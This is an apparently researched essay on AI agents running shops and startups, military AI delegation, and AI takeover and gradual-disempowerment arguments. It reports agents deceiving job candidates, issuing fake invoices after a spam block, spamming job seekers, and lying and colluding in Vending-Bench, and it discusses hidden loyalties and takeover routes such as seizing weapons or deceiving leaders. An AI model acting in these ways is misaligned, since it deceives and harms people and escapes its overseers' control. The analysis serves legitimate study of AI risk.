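Andon Labs then moved on to businesses with employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Luna watched the shop through security cameras. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that staff greeted customers and restocked the shelves.

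Luna also posted job adverts, interviewed candidates by phone and chose whom to hire. A summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* notes that Luna didn't tell some candidates it was an AI, because it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) found that Luna also bought too many candles. The owner has a reason to fix the overbuying because it pays for the surplus, whereas the concealment harmed the candidates.

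The shop, Andon Market, had made sales but no profit by August. In September, the news site SFGate reported that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot. Many human owners fail with boutiques in expensive neighbourhoods, so one unprofitable shop is weak evidence of how Luna compares with a person.

The café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April had a similar start. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the café made $5,700 in sales in about its first month and spent more than $16,000. Some of the spending was for set-up, so the gap overstates the café's running losses.

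Mona was good at paperwork. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers, advertised jobs and secured permits for outdoor seating. It was much worse at ordering supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it ordered the bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, because Mona no longer had access to old orders after they dropped out of the window.

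Better record-keeping could fix much of this, but it wouldn't have prevented every mistake. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. They caught these errors because they knew the kitchen. Willison (2026), in *5th May 2026*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the eggs and of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's odder purchases.

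### Starting a business from nothing

Luna and Mona had premises and staff, but in other tests agents had only money and a computer and had to find customers. In July, the research group Bottleneck Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. The group's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent made several sound changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The agent did better at coding, where results can be checked, than at getting strangers to want the app. The app gained five users and no revenue, and the agent's cash fell from $350 to $250.50.

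Two months later the group gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that none of them earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. Muse put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but a less careful owner might not have noticed them until someone complained.

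The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had stricter rules and better models. On 30 November 2026, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and the ability to start sub-agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

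| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising, filed 21 requests for human help and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Fable was the only agent that sold steadily, mostly funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. It may have been close to breaking even. It turned 1.7 percent of advertising clicks into sales, while a typical business run by people turns about 4 percent. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have brought in roughly $940 more, nearly enough to cover its total loss of $1,013 if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil.

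These losses exclude the cost of running the models. But 77 hours is very little time for a business to make a profit, and no human founders took the same test. Many of them would surely have lost money in that time too.

### Why simulated profit may not carry over

In simulations the same companies' models make a lot of money. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. The agent must find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and pay a daily fee, while some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Astra's profit averaged about $41 a day, or $132 over 77 hours, whereas its successor lost $89 per business over the same length of time with real customers.

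Researchers at Princeton University built CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated startup for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash. The agent sets prices, budgets and strategy, and has to use sales, complaints and cancellations to infer what 26 groups of customers want. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026) reports that most models struggled to keep their initial $1 million. Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $47 million and used $386 of computing.

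The simulated tests are hard and require an agent to stay organised over thousands of decisions, but they don't require it to find customers, the problem that defeated most of the real businesses. In Vending-Bench, sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week, so customers come if the machine has sensible products at sensible prices, whereas Bottleneck Labs' agents had to find customers first. The real shops also dealt with people who invented votes or asked for onion contracts, and a simulation includes such problems only if its designers thought of them.

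Misconduct also has fewer consequences in a simulation, where suppliers can't sue or warn each other. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive behaviour by several Claude models, and *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a TechCrunch story that Opus 5 got a high score by lying and colluding. Some of the simulated profit may therefore come from methods that would ruin a real business or get it sued.

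The gap could close fairly quickly. The best Vending-Bench balance has been rising by about $822 a month, and Claudius improved a lot within a year. But the real-world tests are better evidence of what an employer would get today.

### Advice, approval and action

An agent's authority depends on what happens after it reaches a conclusion. It gives advice if a person decides after considering its suggestion. It needs approval if its decision takes effect only once a person agrees. It acts without approval if its decision takes effect unless someone intervenes. News reports often fail to distinguish these cases, as they did when Luna "fired" a worker in August.

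Andon Labs said Luna was, to its knowledge, the first AI boss to fire a human employee, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). One of the remaining workers confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires. But people did much of the deciding. The dismissed worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it went no further than issuing warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

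Stan quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, saying that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. So the case is fairly good evidence that this AI manager was forgetful, but it doesn't do much to show that AI managers are ruthless.

| Decision | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Prices in the office shop and Andon Market | Set them | Could object afterwards |
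| Purchases in the second phase of Project Vend | Chose the goods and the supplier | Approved the payment |
| Hiring at Andon Market | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Acted as the legal employer |
| Dismissal at Andon Market | Recommended it when asked | Raised it, reviewed it and carried it out |

The agents acted alone most often on decisions that were small, frequent and easy to reverse. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in the agent's voice, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asking "the Board" when it gets stuck. An agent's description of its own independence isn't strong evidence, but this one fits what the visitors saw.

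Ordinary companies follow much the same pattern, and did before language models existed. Airlines have let software adjust fares for decades, and Uber's software assigns trips and sets prices without a dispatcher. Automated dismissals are more contested. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled against Uber over drivers it had removed for suspected fraud, because the company hadn't shown that its staff did much more than confirm what the software had found. Staff had formally made those decisions, but human approval is a weak safeguard when the person giving it lacks the time, information or authority to refuse.

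### What layoffs can and can't reveal

None of these experiments displaced a manager, because Andon Labs opened new businesses and gave them to agents to run from the start. Anthropic said in 2025 that it didn't know whether AI middle managers would replace existing jobs or lead to new kinds of business.

Counts of layoffs attributed to AI rely on employers' explanations, so they may not show how many workers AI has displaced. In 2025, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI, less than 5 percent of all announced cuts. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may blame AI so that it can tell investors it is becoming more efficient, while one that did replace staff with AI may keep quiet to avoid a backlash.

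In October 2025, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in a memo that described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts weren't really driven by AI, at least not yet, and cited culture and too many layers of staff. A count of AI layoffs could therefore differ by about 14,000 depending on which statement it was based on. Such counts also miss jobs that a company never advertises because an agent does the work.

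Even perfect employment figures could miss the change that the gradual forecast describes. A purchasing manager who approves whatever an agent orders keeps the same title and salary, so the statistics wouldn't change. A company can also remove a layer of managers without giving any of their decisions to AI. Better evidence would include the share of orders, prices or shift schedules that take effect before anyone reviews them, and how often reviewers change the ones they check.

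### How delegation could spread without anyone choosing it

Suppose an agent orders a company's supplies and a clerk checks each order. A check costs *r*, a bad order costs *L*, and the agent gets a share *e* of its orders wrong. If the clerk catches every mistake, checking saves *eL* per order, so it is worth the money only while

*e* > *r* / *L*.

If reviewing an order costs $5 and a bad order costs $200, a company should stop reviewing orders once the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 40. For a dismissal, where the review might cost $200 and a lawsuit $100,000, it should keep reviewing until mistakes are rarer than one in 500. This would explain why agents set prices long before they can fire people. The company gives up control of its purchasing without ever deciding to, because it stops paying for reviews that rarely find a mistake.

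Speed also pushes companies to give up human review. If an agent changes 1,000 prices an hour and a person needs a minute to review each one, an hour's changes take nearly 17 hours to review. The reviewer can check a sample, or only the monthly profit, but in practice no longer approves the prices. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that handles 100,000 orders a year can save $500,000 by dropping the $5 check on each order, then use the savings to undercut rivals that still pay for checks.

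Losing skilled staff makes the change hard to reverse. Once the clerks have left, nobody in the company knows which suppliers cheat, and an outsider might charge $20 for the same check. The error rate above which checking pays then rises from 2.5 percent to 10 percent. After the company stops checking, the agent's error rate could therefore quadruple before checks would pay for themselves again.

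The company also has to know *e*, but people stop looking for errors when things seem to be going well. Anthropic noticed this in its own office, where staff gradually stopped trying to trick Claudius because an AI-run shop had become normal. But the experiments provide no evidence about competition, because Andon Labs opened its shops to learn about AI and could afford losses that an ordinary shopkeeper can't.

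The law works against the mechanism by making *L* large. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If courts keep holding companies responsible for what their agents do, an agent that invoices strangers is a serious liability. But the law may do more to keep managers signing off on decisions than to keep them exercising judgement. Corbeels (2026), in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, sees gaps in accountability in the Andon Market case, even though people reviewed that decision. If a manager signs 200 recommendations a day, a court has someone to blame, but the employees have little protection.

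Poor reliability is the bigger obstacle at present. Judging by these shops, few owners would let an agent run a business they depended on. Anthropic argues that an agent doesn't have to be perfect, only competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases. This argument is persuasive for a task such as comparing suppliers, where an ordinary mistake costs a little money. It is less persuasive for a whole business, because an agent that is competitive on average can still make rare mistakes that a human manager would almost never make, such as billing hundreds of strangers for work that was never done. One such mistake could outweigh savings of $50,000 a year.

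Organisations also change slowly. Before an agent can manage purchasing, someone has to connect it to the accounts, write down the staff's unwritten rules, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. This gives a company time to notice problems, and some companies do reverse the change. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had boasted of an AI assistant doing the work of 700 customer service workers, said in 2025 that its focus on cost had lowered quality and that it was recruiting people again. It could do so because experienced customer service workers are easy to find. A manager who knew why the company had stopped trusting a particular supplier would take much longer to replace.

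## Military: how far armed forces delegate to AI

Commanders have strong reasons both to delegate to AI and to hesitate. An army that finds targets slowly may lose to one that finds them quickly, but an army that trusts an agent too much can kill the wrong people. How much commanders delegate depends on the job. In 2026, AI did much of the intelligence analysis and target selection for American forces, and it helped to plan operations and guide drones. People still made most of the decisions to fire.

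### Maven and the war with Iran

The best-documented system is Maven, which the Pentagon began developing in 2017. According to The Nation (2026), it was originally meant to search drone video for signs of insurgents' hideouts so that drone crews didn't have to. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, now also helps officers choose targets. It relies mainly on computer vision to recognise things such as vehicles in images, and recently began using language models too, including Claude.

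Jake Steckler, a GovAI researcher and former US Army aviation officer, examined military AI for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). According to a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official he cites, computer vision raised the number of targets the military processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These are round numbers from one official, so they are best treated as approximate.

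Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day throughout that period, it could supply them about 15 times as fast as the military struck them. In that case, a faster model would add little without more aircraft and munitions. Steckler notes that the United States struggled to get the results it wanted from the bombing.

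The speed limits how much checking human approval can involve. At ten minutes per target, reviewing a day's list of 5,000 would take 104 people an eight-hour shift. At one minute per target, it would take about ten people. A minute may be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but not to find out that a building has become a school. One airstrike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 175 children and teachers. The strike is under formal investigation, so it is too early to blame either the software or the people using it.

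There is much less public evidence about planning. Ubirata Online, a Brazilian news site, reports that AI helped build strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons that carry out an attack together. Claude reportedly played a role in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Steckler notes that it's unclear what the model did. It could have proposed the plan, or it could have summarised documents for the people who wrote it, which would be much less delegation.

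The US military has quickly adopted language models for office work. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the Pentagon's internal AI platform gained 1.7 million active users in about six months, who built 100,000 custom agents and processed some 11 million documents. That averages only six or seven documents per user, so many people were probably just trying it out.

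### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day. A pilot steers most of them by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming often breaks the radio link before the drone reaches its target, so Ukrainian companies have added a form of AI called terminal guidance. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and if the link fails, the drone continues towards it alone.

AI guidance for drones is cheap and seems to work well. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for $300. Steckler cites a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If a drone costs $700 and 15 percent reach their targets, the cost per successful drone is about $4,700. With the module and a 75 percent success rate, it falls to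 about $1,300. That gives an army in a long war a strong reason to buy the module, although the drones still aren't very precise when they arrive.

All of these systems still need at least one pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. A small drone can't carry much computing power. The best object-recognition models that fit on such devices perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and models that reason about a scene are too slow for combat. A drone that chose its own targets would have to distinguish a working tank from a destroyed one, and a soldier from a farmer. Coordinated groups of drones are also immature. The head of The Fourth Law, who has a strong incentive to promote them, called the state of the technology "overstated" in January.

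Jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong incentive to build drones that need no pilot. But a growing number of drones there instead link to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. Wartime competition has therefore encouraged both autonomy and a way to keep human pilots in control.

### The decision to fire

Military lawyers often classify weapons by the role people play in their use. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes three categories. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only on that person's command. A weapon with a human "on the loop" uses force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" selects and attacks targets without any human input.

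For decades, some weapons have been able to attack without further human decisions once activated or launched. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives two examples. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, can shoot down incoming missiles automatically once an operator turns on its automatic mode. A pilot can also launch a missile that later turns on its own sensor, finds an enemy radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, even if the radar is on a hospital roof.

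How much choice machines have therefore matters more than whether they ever decide to fire. The Phalanx chooses, for a few minutes, among objects flying towards one ship. An agent that could target any vehicle in a city over several weeks would have far more authority, even if a lawyer put both in the same category.

American policy leaves the military a lot of room to delegate to AI. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Steckler thinks the wording is deliberately loose. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 countries called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Either phrase could cover an officer who approves a target every minute, though the second sounds stricter.

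The rules for nuclear weapons are clearer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A government could break either commitment, but an AI company couldn't get around them through individual contracts, as it might with drones.

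### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies have tried to set limits of their own. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract to supply Claude to the Pentagon that banned using it for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. According to *The future we feared is already here*, an opinion column in the Oman Observer, the Pentagon came to see these limits as a company demanding operational control over the military. Talks collapsed over a clause that barred the Pentagon from using Claude to analyse commercial data in bulk.

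The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that normally goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington upheld it in a separate case. One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

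The Pentagon has a reasonable point that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country fights. But it could have acted on that by buying from another company. Blacklisting the supplier also shows every other company that it might be punished for refusing.

The clause that ended the talks was about surveillance, so the dispute is weaker evidence of plans for robot armies than the headlines implied. Anthropic also does not refuse all work on military drones. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that the company pitched for a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop autonomous drone swarms that take spoken commands.

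Other companies accepted looser terms. OpenAI says it will prevent its models from running fully autonomous weapons by keeping them in the cloud rather than on the weapons. This is a real obstacle, because a weapon that depends on a distant data centre is useless without a connection. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the American military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. But a model in the cloud can still choose targets for a person who barely reviews them.

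Google's limits are weaker. According to a Reuters report cited in a Fudan University commentary, Google's classified contract allows "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the AI reportedly should not be used in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but Google can't veto lawful operations, so the Pentagon would judge what counts as appropriate. Employees protested at several companies and some resigned, but the military still got its models, and it has enough suppliers that one company's refusal can't restrain it.

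### A nuclear war game

None of these contracts puts a language model in command, so researchers have to use games to study how one would behave in that role. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

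In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or met its rival's demands, though some reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

The 95 percent figure is not an estimate of how often a model in command would use nuclear weapons. The models lost nothing by destroying an imaginary city, and may have treated the crisis as fiction. The deadline's effect also suggests that the result depends heavily on the rules Payne chose. Human players in the same game would provide a useful comparison, as would newer models, since the ones tested are all at least about a year old.

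A war game can still provide good reasons not to put a model in command. If adding a deadline makes a model much more aggressive, a general shouldn't trust it in a real crisis, which is likely to involve deadlines too. But good behaviour in a game would be weak evidence that a model was safe, because simulated results may not hold in reality. Profits in a simulated vending machine, for example, didn't carry over to real shops. The game also tests a role that no armed force is known to have given a model. A model that drafts three options for a tired officer is closer to current practice, and its influence would depend on how often the officer asked for other options.

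### Steckler's case against a military takeover

A system seeking dominance would eventually have to defeat armed people or make them give up. Cotra's account of a takeover in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) ends with rogue agents seizing "hard power" from governments and militaries that depend on AI. Steckler replied in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (30 October 2026) that this last step is much harder than it sounds. Even an AI seeking hard power would have to seize existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces to stand down.

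Military weapons are difficult for AI agents to seize because most are kept off the internet. The American military has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and people operate and guard its aircraft, ships and tanks. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and drones. He says agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

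Military helicopters need fuel, spare parts and orders, which arrive through networks that agents could attack. In 2021, criminals broke into the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast for several days. An agent with that kind of access could weaken an army for a while without being able to fly any of its aircraft, but it would still have to deal with about two million armed people.

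An AI would need factories to build its own arsenal, and robot production is far too slow for it to do so in days. It could instead take over automated factories or pay people to make the weapons. Drones like Ukraine's would make an arsenal fairly cheap, since 9,000 of them at $1,000 each cost $9 million. But Ukraine also has tens of thousands of pilots and people to launch the drones. An AI could try to fly the drones itself, but it would then depend on the radio links that jamming is meant to break.

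Kaveh (2026) similarly complains in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that these scenarios treat the physical world as another computer to hack and leave out the time it takes to haul material. But he is arguing against human extinction by 2030, and an AI could take control of a country while moving far less material.

The remaining route is to deceive leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or to threaten them into it, perhaps by controlling something as dangerous as the nuclear arsenal. This needs the fewest robots, so it may be the most plausible of the three. People further down the chain of command would still have to be convinced that they should obey. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was false, and he was right. His case is reassuring about human judgement, but much less so about a system that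 relied on one man that night.

### Eight barriers to adoption

An army would be much easier to seize if it had already replaced its people with AI. In a Carnegie study, Steckler explains why he thinks that replacement will take a long time. He groups the barriers into technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight, and uses autonomous drones as the main example.

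The Pentagon's Replicator programme ran into several of these problems at once. It began in 2023 and aimed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Committees from the different services had chosen the aircraft, and separate offices managed the Switchblade and its munition. American manufacturers also can't easily copy Ukraine's use of cheap Chinese parts. One manufacturer said that building a drone without those parts was "literally 100 times more expensive".

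Steckler saw the cultural problem himself. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones, which took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and it kept the programme until 2025. This suggests that an army may keep using a bad system for a decade because nobody wants to report that it doesn't work.

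Soldiers also have to trust the software. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Pentagon orders can do little to overcome a captain's reluctance to try new software in battle.

The study is a set of well-chosen cases and interviews, so it can't measure how much each barrier slows adoption. Because Steckler wrote both works, the study isn't independent support for his essay. But in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) similarly concludes that the American problem is institutional and not technological.

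A bigger limitation is that most of the barriers apply to hardware. Steckler chose autonomous drones partly because they are among the hardest cases, and he accepts that software is simpler to build and spread. The Pentagon's AI platform debuted 54 days after the order to launch it, and Maven changed how the military picked its targets without new aircraft. The barriers are therefore good evidence that a robot army won't appear in the near future, but weaker evidence that officers won't come to rely on AI for their decisions.

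### Whether competition removes the barriers

Cotra expects rivalry to force militaries to delegate to AI. *Could a company overpower nations*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. If one country's AI can find weaknesses or direct weapons faster than people can respond, its rivals will need AI to defend themselves. Eventually every military would depend wholly on AI because the others did, and even generals who disliked this would accept it for fear of losing.

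Steckler cites the LessWrong post *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* as a summary of how such delegation could lead to an AI takeover. In the most common scenario, according to Steckler, a military builds AI-enabled weapons and hands control of them to an AI, which then uses them against people. The AI would not have to acquire its own factories, because taxpayers would already have paid for the weapons.

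Careful testing might not reveal that a military AI has a hidden loyalty. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that such a system could be loyal to a person or to some goal of its own, and behave well until it had a chance to act on that loyalty. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that do this. Cotra adds that the American and Chinese systems might cooperate against both governments, since companies would probably have trained them in similar ways. That is more speculative. The agents at Hugging Face worked together when they faced the same obstacle, but secretly making a deal with an enemy's AI would be much harder.

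Some evidence suggests that pressure does remove barriers. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and can now do it in as little as two weeks. The United States used a new attack drone, LUCAS, in combat less than a year after signing the contract. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its weapons-testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74 percent. Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants a "wartime approach to blockers" that slow AI adoption. Steckler included testing among his eight barriers, but he wanted to modernise it rather than remove it.

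Steckler partly agrees. He expects a total war against a country such as China to reduce most of the barriers, but not all, because some factories and parts wouldn't exist yet. Ukraine is the nearest real case, and it supports both sides. Fighting for survival, it adopted AI guidance very quickly, but after more than four years of full-scale war it still wanted more pilots.

Competition could eventually lead armies to replace commanders as well as pilots with AI. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that armies have layers of command because human cognition is limited. No general could give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers, but software might direct 10,000 robots as one group. An army that did this well would be at a disadvantage if it had to wait for a human officer's decision. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, says he expects competition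 to push people out of such decisions over decades. Cyberwarfare will probably change first, because it needs no new vehicles and already happens at machine speed.

I think Cotra is probably right about the direction and Steckler about the pace, at least for weapons. Their disagreement matters most if AI research speeds up a lot. If AI becomes far more capable within two years, most armies will still have their present equipment, which supports Steckler's view, but if it takes twenty years, they will have had time to delegate a great deal to AI.

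### Multiplying the steps

Steckler admits that a sufficiently capable AI might overcome any one of the obstacles he describes, but argues that it is very unlikely to overcome all of them, as it would have to. If a takeover needed five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be 0.5^5, or about 3 percent.

The trouble is that the steps probably aren't independent. A war between great powers would make several of them easier at once, and so would an AI far more capable than any person. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of such a world, in which each step has a 90 percent chance. To keep the average for each step at 50 percent, its chance in the other worlds has to be about 33 percent. The chance of all five steps is then

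0.3 × 0.9^5 + 0.7 × 0.33^5 ≈ 0.18.

So the answer rises from 3 percent to 18 percent, although anyone asked about a single step would still say 50 percent. The gap grows as the story gets longer:

| Number of steps | All independent | 30% chance of a world where each step is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |

This happens because each success is evidence about which world we are in. The chance that the next step succeeds is 64 percent after one success and 88 percent after four. In the right-hand column, adding five more obstacles to the list therefore reduces the scenario's probability by less than half, though the longer list may make the scenario feel absurd.

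The 30 percent is invented and the result depends heavily on it, so none of these numbers is a forecast. If the chance of the dangerous world is 5 percent and the averages stay the same, the chance of all five steps happening is only about 5 percent, which is fairly close to Steckler's position. He could reasonably reply that the dispute is now about how likely that world is. He would be right, and a list of obstacles can't settle that question.

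Having several routes also raises the total chance of success. Three independent routes with a 3 percent chance each give about a 9 percent chance that at least one works, though real routes would share many of the same obstacles.

Success at one step could also make the next one harder. If agents took over an AI company and anyone noticed, armed forces would have a strong reason to disconnect that company's models. Steckler expects the physical bottlenecks to take long enough for the world to become more alert to the danger. This could push the probability below the 3 percent, but only if people respond to the warnings for long enough. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

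## The argument for gradual loss of control, and its critics

Steckler's obstacles protect people from an AI that has to fight for power, but they help much less if companies and governments gradually hand power over because doing so is useful. Most of the theory behind this forecast comes from three works, which disagree about how the process would end.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) because he doubted the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

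In the first half of his account, the trouble comes from pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so organisations get much better at hitting their targets without improving as much at what the targets are meant to measure. For example, a police force that wants fewer complaints could prevent crime or make complaining harder, and a system that tries millions of strategies will find whichever is easier.

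For a while people notice such problems and choose better targets. Eventually the systems become so complex that people need AI to fix them, and that AI also works towards a measurable target. Christiano thinks most people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

The second half adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and performing well helps such a system gain influence. Testing for trustworthiness could backfire by favouring systems that are good at seeming trustworthy. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. If they became common, he expects a sudden breakdown in which people lose control completely, so one of the founding texts of the gradual forecast also includes a takeover scenario.

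### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could gradually lose control even if no AI seeks influence and every system does what its owner asks. On this argument, making each AI obedient would not be enough to prevent that loss.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments serve people fairly well, at least compared with how badly they could. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the institutions also depend on people's work, regardless of how anyone votes. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

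In the economy, businesses depend on people for labor. Payments for labor have made up around 60 percent of American economic output for over a century. Most people have money because businesses need their work, and businesses make what people want in order to earn that money. If AI did the work, the money would by default go elsewhere, and businesses would try to please whoever received it.

A state funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. These states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army while asking little of ordinary people and giving them little say. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect as oil revenue.

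Rulers, even dictators, also need soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse or stand aside during an uprising. Automated forces would remove that check, and automated surveillance could stop many uprisings before they began.

Citizens can lose influence over their government even if no one abolishes their rights. Suppose they want a reform that would cost the government 5 percent of its revenue, and they can withhold a tenth of the taxes on their work by striking, working less or leaving. If those taxes supply 80 percent of revenue, refusing the reform costs the government 8 percent, so it should give in. If they supply only 30 percent, refusing costs 3 percent, and the government can ignore them.

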